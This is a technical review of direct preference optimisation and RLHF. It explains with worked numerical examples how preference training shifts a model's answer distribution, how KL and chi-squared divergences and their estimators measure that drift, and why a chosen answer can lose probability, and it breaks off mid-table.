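# Distribution shift during preference optimisation and its effect on how language models rank answers

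## What is preference fine-tuning, and what does it mean to rank answers correctly?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models. Developers take a model that can already answer questions and train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, the answer that a person or another model has marked as better is called the chosen answer, and the other is called the rejected answer. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Much of the research concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method introduced in 2023.

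All of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, so a training update that changes the probabilities of two answers also changes those of many others. After thousands of updates, the model may write text that it would hardly ever have written before. Researchers call this change distribution shift. A model can order the training pairs correctly and still order other answers badly, including the ones it now writes. How serious this is depends partly on what "ordering correctly" means, and researchers use the phrase for several different measurements.

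### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out in their tutorial. For a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens:

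π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. The totals are large negative numbers even for ordinary text. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a log-probability of about −51, or a chance of less than one in a billion trillion. Log-probabilities are therefore useful mainly for comparing answers or models. Length affects these comparisons, because each further token can only lower the total.

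After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts x with good answers y and raise the log-probability the model π assigns to those answers, by minimising the average of −log π(y | x). This trains the model to imitate whoever wrote the answers, moving its distribution towards theirs.

SFT data contains no bad answers, so a model can't learn from it which of two plausible answers is better. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on chosen answers alone. The models did not become significantly more likely to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. To learn this ranking, a model needs both the chosen and the rejected answer. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model, and developers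 keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model, for comparison.

### Collecting pairs

In Zeng and colleagues' example of a pair, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology and a new date. The other tells the student to say that they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Labellers mark the first as better.

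In the original recipe, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model writes both answers and people choose between them. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, because new answers and labels cost money. The answers in these datasets came from other models, so the reference model may give them very little probability, creating a mismatch before preference training begins. When the model that wrote the answers is not available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen answers to bring the reference model closer to the data.

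Most preference datasets label each pair of answers with one rater's verdict or only the majority's, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a pair on which 51% of people would agree gets the same label as one on which everybody would.

### From preferences to a training loss

To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of the chosen answer y_w beating the rejected answer y_l depends only on the difference between their scores:

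P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these chances.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is convenient but not true. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists ways it fails, including disagreement between annotators and preferences that run in a circle. Zeng and colleagues show how disagreement can produce such circles. Three people each rank three answers consistently, yet two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences. Standard DPO inherits the assumption, so even a perfectly trained model can represent people's preferences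 only as accurately as Bradley-Terry does.

The older way of using the scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train an explicit reward model, typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. They then tune the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. For each prompt, the tuned model π should maximise

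average of r(x, y) over answers y from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers that the tuned model writes. A larger constant β penalises drift from the reference model more heavily. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

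This objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best tuned model is therefore π\* itself. Compared with the reference model, an answer gains a factor of e over another for every β by which its reward is higher. An answer to which the reference model gives no probability at all stays at zero.

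Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every possible answer. DPO gets around this by reading the solution backwards. Solved for the reward, the equation becomes

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable model π in place of π\*, which leaves a loss that anyone can compute from a fixed list of pairs:

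loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the tuned model and under the reference model. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. DPO thus needs no separate reward model, and the tuned model need not generate answers during training. Each gradient descent step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with most weight on pairs where the rejected answer still has the higher implicit reward. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue.

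Substituting π for π\* has a drawback, however. The RLHF objective averages over answers that the tuned model writes, so drift raises the penalty wherever it occurs, but the DPO loss contains only the answers in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi say that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during the optimisation that leads to it. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a small example from earlier work. A reference model gives half its probability to answer A, half to answer B and none to answer C, and the dataset contains one pair, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when B's probability falls to zero, even if most of that probability moves to C, which is not in the data. Under RLHF, all of it moves to A. Real models cannot set the three probabilities freely, so the example proves only that the loss permits such an outcome, and experiments are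 needed to find out how often training produces one.

### A worked example

In one example, β is 0.1, a common value, and the reference model gives the rejected answer in a pair a higher probability than the preferred one.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −60 | −50 |
| Log-probability under the tuned model | −64 | −58 |
| Change | −4 | −8 |
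| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Before training, the tuned model and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards and the margin are zero. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After training, the margin is −0.4 − (−0.8) = +0.4 and the loss has fallen to −log σ(0.4), or 0.513, so training has gone well as measured by the loss.

The rejected answer is about 3,000 times less likely than before, as intended, but the chosen answer has also become about 55 times less likely, which needs a separate explanation. The rejected answer is still 400 times likelier than the chosen one, down from 22,000 times. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, the probability removed from these two has gone to other answers, and the pair's training loss does not depend on which ones.

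A different outcome would have produced the same loss. Suppose the chosen answer had risen from −60 to −56 while the rejected one stayed at −50. The implicit rewards would be +0.4 and 0, and the margin would again be +0.4. We therefore cannot tell from the loss alone whether a model has made the chosen answer more likely or made both answers less likely.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Did the model in this example learn to rank the pair correctly? That depends on the measure.

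**Implicit-reward accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward (a positive margin). In the example it is 1. Researchers use it mainly to monitor training. For instance, *MINT* (2026) includes the log of a DPO run on emotional-support conversations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On held-out pairs, the loss fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and accuracy rose from near chance to about 0.84. Such a curve shows that the model is fitting the preferences and that the fit carries over to new pairs from the same source. But implicit-reward accuracy measures change relative to the reference model, so it cannot show which answer the tuned model is more likely to write.

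**Likelihood ranking accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the tuned model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. In the example it is 0. Chen and colleagues, who studied it at length, consider it the more important of the two in practice, since users receive answers drawn from the tuned model's probabilities and not from the ratio between two models. A simple identity connects the two measures:

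log(π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)) = margin / β + log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

In the example, this is −6 = 4 − 10. The reference model favours the dispreferred answer by 10 nats, and training has reduced that gap by 4. Reversing the order would require a margin above 1.0, which corresponds to a loss below 0.313. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, a loss of 0.6 or less on that pair guarantees that the tuned model does too. The loss of 0.513 here is below that threshold, but the guarantee does not apply because the reference model ranked the pair incorrectly.

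Likelihood ranking accuracy has the weakness that it depends on answer length. Chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, and longer answers have lower probabilities regardless of their merit. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens corrects for length, and Chen and colleagues report accuracy with and without this correction. They doubt that the corrected figure means much in practice, because it is unclear how to sample answers from length-corrected probabilities. They use ranking accuracy to examine what preference training does to a model, and do not recommend it as a measure of the model's quality. The standard measure of quality is the win rate, which is how often a human or machine judge prefers the tuned model's answers to a baseline's.

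Researchers usually compute both accuracies on pairs from an existing dataset, whose answers stay the same as the model changes. **On-policy accuracy** instead uses pairs of answers sampled from the current tuned model. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training.) A person, a stronger model or an automatic checker has to label these new pairs, and the labels go out of date as training continues. The score being tested can be the implicit reward, the probability or the output of an explicit reward model. On-policy accuracy shows whether a ranking learnt from old answers still holds for the answers the model writes now. This matters most where the ranking guides further training, because errors in ranking the model's own answers then affect what it writes next. The worked example contains no answers from the tuned model, so it cannot provide a value for on-policy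 accuracy.

### Which distribution shift?

In this report, "distribution shift" means the change in the answers a model produces to a given prompt as preference training moves it away from the reference model. In machine learning, the term also covers other kinds of shift. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) deals with shifts between training and use in the prompts, the mix of user groups and the labels, and holds the distribution of answer pairs fixed. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) deals with people whose preferences change over time, using a version of Bradley-Terry in which the reward depends on the date.

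Training itself can shift a model's answers, even when the prompts and people stay the same. This shift is distinct from the mismatch that arises when other models wrote the training pairs, but the two can add up, since a model may start some way from its data and then move further away during tuning. Zeng and colleagues warn that either kind of gap between a model's outputs and the preference data can significantly affect DPO's performance.

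### Where preference training sits today

Developers no longer train every model on preference pairs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, notes that they often skip this step for agents and for reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check.

Other developers' reports show that they still use preference tuning, though at different stages of training. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) place DPO after SFT and before reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that most recent reasoning models had been trained without preference tuning, which developers saw mainly as a way to match human values and tastes, but they argue that it can also add capability. For their reasoning model, they took each chosen answer from Qwen 3 32B, a strong model, and each rejected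 answer from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Further SFT on the strong model's answers made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between the two models' answers made it better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another Olmo 3 preference set: 125,000 pairs that likewise contrast a strong model with a weak one, 125,000 in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and the loser from the answers of 23 open models, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Such pairs are largely or wholly produced by other models.

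Mistral, by contrast, trains its models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters with an online form of DPO, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). The current model writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranks them. The chat versions go through this step after SFT. The reasoning versions go through it last, after reinforcement learning, to improve their conversation.

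## How is a model's drift from its starting point measured?

Researchers summarise distribution shift with several numbers. We can calculate all of them exactly in a toy case where a prompt has only three possible answers: the chosen answer and the rejected answer of a training pair, and "other", which stands for everything else the model could write. The table compares a reference model with two models, A and B, tuned from it.

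| | Reference model | Tuned model A | Tuned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Rejected answer | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Chosen-to-rejected ratio | 1.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| Chi-squared | 0 | 4.7 | 0.22 |
| Probability left on the pair | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Both tuned models have raised the chosen-to-rejected ratio from 1.25 to 4. The margin depends only on how much this ratio has changed, so with β at 0.1 both models have a margin of 0.116, and both losses have fallen from 0.693 to 0.637. Both also give the chosen answer the higher probability. But model A writes something outside the pair three times out of four, while model B does so no more often than the reference model.

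### Reverse and forward KL divergence

The KL penalty in RLHF uses reverse KL, the average over the tuned model's answers:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over y of π(y | x) × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

For model A, the chosen answer contributes −0.183 nats, the rejected answer −0.104 and "other" +1.511, for a total drift of 1.22 nats. Almost all of the drift comes from "other", which is text that the reference model seldom wrote.

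Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = sum over y of π_ref(y | x) × log(π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x))

For forward KL, the contributions are 0.458, 0.832 and −0.201, about 1.09 nats in total, and the largest now comes from the rejected answer. Forward KL is high when the tuned model has stopped writing what the reference model writes. Because the two directions give different values, KL is not a true distance, although people often call it "KL distance", as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out.

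The two directions of KL divergence can differ enormously. Suppose training moved all of the rejected answer's probability to the chosen one, giving 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Reverse KL would be only 0.53 nats, while forward KL would be infinite. This change matches the preference label, but neither measure distinguishes wanted changes from unwanted ones.

When drift is small, the choice of divergence hardly matters. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains that for two nearly equal distributions, all the usual divergences of this family reduce to the same quadratic function of the change in parameters, up to a constant factor. For model B, for example, reverse KL is 0.12, forward KL is 0.14 and half of chi-squared is 0.11. For model A, which has drifted further, these figures are 1.22, 1.09 and 2.36. Because KL is roughly quadratic for small changes, its square root grows roughly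 in proportion to the change, so some researchers plot results against the square root instead.

The KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum, over all token positions, of the KL between their next-token distributions, averaged over text that the tuned model writes. A mean of 0.03 nats per token adds up to 6 nats over a 200-token answer, so a reported KL is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a total per answer or a mean per token. The difference matters particularly for DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cite earlier work in which DPO-trained models wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. Longer answers raise the total even when the drift per token stays the same.

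### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

The chi-squared divergence gives much more weight to answers that the reference model hardly ever wrote:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over y of (π(y | x) − π_ref(y | x))² / π_ref(y | x)

For model A, the chosen answer contributes 0.18, the rejected answer 0.31 and "other" 4.23, for a total of 4.7. Some definitions, such as the one in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), include a factor of ½.

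This number matters because it is linked to coverage, which means how well the answers in the training data represent those that a better model would write. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging the ratio π / π_ref over answers from the model of interest, π. This average, the coverage coefficient C, equals 1 + χ², with χ² as defined above. It is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 5.7 for model A. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can never exceed log C, which is 1.74 here.

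Dividing by π_ref assumes that the reference model wrote the training answers, which is usually false for public datasets. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, instead divide by the probability under the distribution that produced the data. A tuned model can then be close to its reference model and still have poor coverage, because the training pairs came from a different source.

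Huang and colleagues argue that chi-squared, unlike KL, indicates how far a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference model's answers to the tuned model's. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, if a reward model's errors on the reference model's answers have a root mean square of e, its average error on the tuned model's answers is at most √C × e. For model A, this limit is about 2.4e, and a reward model that scores both answers in the pair correctly and is wrong only about "other" nearly reaches it.

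KL gives no such guarantee. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to 5% while shrinking all other probabilities in proportion, reverse KL is only 0.49 nats, but C is about 2,500 and the average error can be 50 times e. An explicit reward model, or DPO's implicit reward, could be badly wrong about that one answer without anyone noticing in tests on the reference model's output.

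In theoretical work, the amount of data a method needs also depends on this coefficient. Huang and colleagues prove that for their chi-squared-based variant of DPO, the number of pairs required grows with the coefficient of the model one hopes to match. For standard DPO, they cite results in which the number grows with the largest coefficient among all the models that training could produce.

These ratios become enormous for real text, where every answer is a long string with a tiny probability. Two answers that differ in one word count as entirely different, even though a label on one is highly informative about the other. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser definition, which describes each answer by a vector of features and compares how much those features vary in the two distributions. The coefficient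 is the smallest C such that, in every direction, the features vary at most C times as much under the target model as in the data. It never exceeds the largest probability ratio and may be far smaller. However, it depends on the choice of features, and the theory assumes that a model's log-probabilities are linear in them, apart from normalisation.

### Estimating KL from samples

With three answers one can add up every term. A language model has too many possible answers for that, so researchers sample answers from the tuned model, score each under both models and average. Schulman describes three ways of doing this, which most later work calls k1, k2 and k3. Let r be the ratio π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) for a sampled answer y. An estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples is the true KL, and its standard deviation says how much a single sample typically misses by. For model A,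 whose true reverse KL is 1.22, the values are:

| Estimator | Formula | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| k2 | (log r)² / 2 | 1.71 | 0.65 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 1.22 | 0.88 |

The k1 estimator applies the definition of reverse KL to one sample. It is unbiased but noisy, and a single sample can give a negative value although the true KL is never negative. The k2 estimator is never negative and is less noisy, but it is biased, by 40% here. For k3, Schulman adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages zero over the tuned model's answers, so it introduces no bias. It also tends to be high when −log r is low, which cancels some of the noise. Since log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 cannot be negative.

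How well each estimator works depends on how far the model has moved. Schulman tested them on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3, and k2 had a bias of 0.2%. At a true KL of 0.5, k2's bias was 25%, and the standard deviation was 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3. Schulman concluded that k3 was the better choice.

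For a DPO-tuned language model, however, k1 varied less than k3. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained a small model, GPT-2, with DPO to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The KL averaged 6.76 nats over the prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. With ten samples per prompt, the standard deviation was still 0.79 for k3, compared with 0.05 for k1.

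Negative reviews caused the problem, because the reference model wrote them readily and the tuned model almost never did. When one appeared in a sample, r was enormous and so was k3. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing the ratio. Preference training is meant to make some likely answers very unlikely, so k3 on whole answers is a risky way to measure its effects.

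Their remedy uses information the models have already computed. At each position in a sampled answer, k1 compares the two models' probabilities for only the token that was sampled, while their estimator compares them for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the exact KL for that position. The sum over the answer is still unbiased, is never negative and provably has no more variance than k1. In the GPT-2 test, the estimator reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11. The improvement is modest because the estimate still varies with the text that the tuned model happens to write before each position.

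The same model's mean KL of 6.76 nats implies an average coverage coefficient of at least 860 on those prompts, by the inequality between KL and coverage.

Many training programs use these estimators to hold drift down as well as to report it, and an estimator that gives the right value can give the wrong push. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, analysed k1 and k3 computed token by token and summed over an answer. On fresh answers from the model in training, both sums average to the correct reverse KL. Their gradients, which determine how the penalty changes the weights, are a different matter:

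- Subtracting k1 from the reward gives the correct gradient.
- Adding k1 directly to the loss gives a gradient that averages zero, so the supposed penalty contributes only noise.
- Adding k3 to the loss, as in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, gives a biased gradient. Worked out from their formula, it is the gradient of the forward KL between next-token distributions, on text that the tuned model wrote.

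Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Runs with k1 in the loss were often unstable, and runs with k3 in the reward collapsed. The correct gradient produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions, which were outside the training subject. The runs used reinforcement learning with checkable answers rather than preference training, but RLHF uses the same penalty. A developer who reports only "a KL penalty of 0.1" has therefore not fully specified how the model's drift was limited.

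### What an offline DPO log contains

These measurements require answers from the tuned model, and offline DPO generates none. Its logs contain the log-probabilities of the dataset's chosen and rejected answers under both models. Applying the k3 estimator to these gives a non-negative measure of the difference between the models, but it does not equal the KL divergence in either direction. The documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which computes k3, states that the estimate is unbiased only on tokens generated by the model being scored.

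Model A shows how inaccurate an estimate from logged answers can be. A log would contain a log-ratio of −0.92 for the chosen answer and −2.08 for the rejected one. Averaging them as k1 gives −1.50, which is impossible because KL cannot be negative. Averaging k3 over the pair gives 2.75, more than twice the true figure. Reweighting the logged answers cannot fix this, because the term that matters most, the +2.01 for "other", belongs to an answer that is not in the data. Measuring the reverse KL requires having the tuned model write answers to a set of prompts and scoring them under both models.

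One also cannot tell from β how far a model has moved. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation with seven values of β. At the same settings, the smallest model ended up at much higher KL than the others. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, generally ended up at lower KL than DPO. KL also kept rising within a single pass through the data, even though β stayed constant.

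The logs do contain an estimate of forward KL, if one condition holds. Forward KL needs answers from the reference model, and developers often create that model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. If the fine-tuning worked well, the chosen answers look like samples from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use this to reinterpret the mean implicit reward of the chosen answers:

mean of β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) ≈ −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

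On this reading, the mean chosen reward starts at zero and must become negative as the tuned model moves away from its starting point, whatever the direction. If the mean is −0.5 and β is 0.1, the forward KL is about 5 nats. Falling chosen rewards are therefore expected as the model moves and are not in themselves a fault. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this mean on held-out data, some decline accompanied better summaries.

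How good the approximation is depends on the reference model. Writing p for the distribution that the chosen answers came from, an exact version is

mean of log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) = KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π)

The approximation is exact if the reference model matches p, because the first term on the right is then zero. Otherwise, the mean can rise above zero as the tuned model moves towards the chosen answers, and the model may have drifted considerably even when the mean is near zero. This is a real possibility when a stronger model wrote the chosen answers, as one did for Olmo 3. In the three-answer example, p differs from the reference model's distribution because the chosen answer is always the same. The mean chosen reward in that example is −0.092, whereas the formula would give −0.109.

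### Cheaper signs of drift

The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers require no extra computation, and unlike the loss, they show whether both answers have become less likely. Such a fall is harder to interpret because, as Viano and colleagues point out, a preference label doesn't record whether both answers were good, both were bad, or one was good and the other bad. If both were bad, the model should make both less likely, so a fall in the chosen answer's probability is an improvement.

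Adding the two probabilities gives the total left on the pair. For model A, this total fell from 0.9 to 0.25, so 65 percentage points moved to "other". In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tracked the logarithm of this total in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 1% of a public preference dataset for 100 passes, a deliberately extreme set-up. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fell, so the total did too, and the KL from the reference model was large. They conclude that probability was moving to answers unlike those in the data.

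The toy example makes that conclusion look safer than it is. Real answers have tiny probabilities, so almost all of the probability lies outside the pair from the start. In the worked example with log-probabilities of −60 and −50, the log of the total follows the likelier answer, falling from about −50 to −58, and the amount of probability that leaves the pair is negligible. Cho and colleagues also assume that answers similar to the two in the pair probably become less likely. That is plausible, but the total cannot confirm it, because the probability might equally have gone to paraphrases of the chosen answer.

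A model can also drift far from the reference model when the total probability of the chosen and rejected answers is high. In the same experiment, Cho and colleagues tested a loss that combines DPO with further fine-tuning on the chosen answers. This loss pushed the probability of the chosen answers in the training set towards 100%. The pair's total probability therefore rose, but KL from the reference model was again large.

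The last of the indicators that need little compute is the distance between a model's current weights and its starting weights, which can be calculated from two saved copies of the model without prompts or samples. Chen and colleagues recorded this distance for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters during DPO. At small distances, likelihood ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. At larger distances, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

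A weight change of a given size may greatly alter a model's answers or barely affect them, depending on its direction. In the simplified models that Kim and colleagues study, where log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from normalisation, the squared distance between the weights gives an upper bound on KL. This bound does not carry over to real networks, which are not linear in their weights. Distances also cannot be compared between models of different sizes. They are most useful for ordering the checkpoints of one training run.

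### Equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

Reverse KL remains the standard measure of drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives reasons for caution about judging one method more efficient than another because its answers are better at the same KL. The paper compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model selects one, with no change to the weights. It calculates KL for best-of-n with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for selecting from 1,000 answers and about 10 for selecting from 60,000.

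Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. Best-of-n searches close to the original model, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more similar when compared at equal reward-model scores instead of equal KL.

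They advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, though within one method it gave clean and predictable trends. Some changes to a model add KL without affecting the reward. If a tuned model opened every answer with a greeting that the reference model used once in a thousand times, that habit alone would add 6.9 nats. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL. A DPO run and an online run with the same KL may therefore have changed quite different things, and one has to examine the answers to find out which.

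## Why can the chosen answer lose probability while it still beats the rejected one?

In the worked example with log-probabilities of −60 and −50, training lowered the loss even though the chosen answer became about 55 times less likely. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement. It can occur under this loss, but whether it does depends on how the model's parameters link the probabilities of the two answers.

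### What the gradient controls

Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. Let g_l be the same for the rejected answer. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

s × (g_w − g_l), where s = learning rate × β × σ(−margin)

The effect of this step on either answer is the inner product of the step with that answer's own gradient. (An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction.) For a small step:

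change in log π(y_w | x) ≈ s × (g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l | x) ≈ s × (g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives s times the squared length of g_w − g_l, which is never negative, so a small enough step never narrows the gap between the two answers. The chosen answer can still lose probability, because it gains s × (g_w · g_w) from its own term in the loss but loses s × (g_w · g_l) when the step pushes the rejected answer down. For example, if g_w is (1, 0) and g_l is (2, 1), the chosen answer changes by −1 × s and the rejected one by −3 × s. Both fall, and the gap widens by 2 × s.

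The chosen answer can lose probability only if the rejected answer's gradient points partly in the same direction as the chosen answer's and is larger. Both conditions are easy to meet. Gradients add up over tokens, so a longer answer tends to have a larger gradient. Tokens with probability near 1 contribute almost nothing, while improbable tokens contribute a lot. SFT on the chosen answers makes their tokens more probable, so those tokens contribute less.

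The push also lasts a long time. The factor σ(−margin) starts at 0.5 and is still 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. With β at 0.1, the gap must widen by 30 nats to reach a margin of 3.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace the chosen answer's loss of probability to an imbalance between the two answers' gradients. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities and find that the rejected answer's gradient is π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) times as large as the chosen one's. As the rejected answer becomes rare, its gradient grows without limit and the chosen answer's gradient shrinks to zero. They conclude that DPO degenerates into only suppressing rejected answers. However, this imbalance depends on differentiating with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are equal and opposite throughout training and shrink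 together, so the asymmetry that makes the chosen answer fall must come from how the parameters affect the two log-probabilities.

### How the two updates interfere

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of answers to a request for an email that recruits retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both answers refuse, begin with "I" and end by asking whether the model can help with something else. The opening "I" follows the same prompt in both answers, so its log-probability cancels out of the loss. The closing question follows two slightly different refusals, so the loss pushes the probability of each of its words up after the chosen refusal and down after the rejected one. The model represents these similar contexts in nearly the same way, so each push affects the question's probability in both. If the downward push is stronger, the question becomes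 less likely after either refusal.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, developed a general way to describe this kind of influence. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it for the first token of an answer. After a training step on prompt x with answer y, the change in the log-probabilities on another prompt x′ is approximately

−learning rate × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

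G describes how the training example pushes the scores of the possible next tokens up or down. K measures how strongly the model's parameters link the two prompts, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. When K is zero, training on x does not change the model's predictions for x′. A partly written answer is also a context for the next token, so the same reasoning applies to two answers to one prompt.

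A toy model with three tokens shows how the chosen answer can lose probability. Like a real language model, it turns the prompt into a vector called the hidden embedding. Each token has an output vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the output vectors are (2, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 2) for "No" and (−2, 1) for "Never", and the hidden embedding starts at (0, 2). In the training pair, "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" is the rejected one.

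If the output vectors stay fixed, gradient descent moves the hidden embedding along (1, 1), the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Moving the embedding by (1, 1) adds 2 to the score of "Yes", adds 1 to the score of "No" and subtracts 1 from the score of "Never".

| Moves of (1, 1) | "Yes" | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | Loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.693 |
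| 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.0002 | 0.437 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.000002 | 0.313 |

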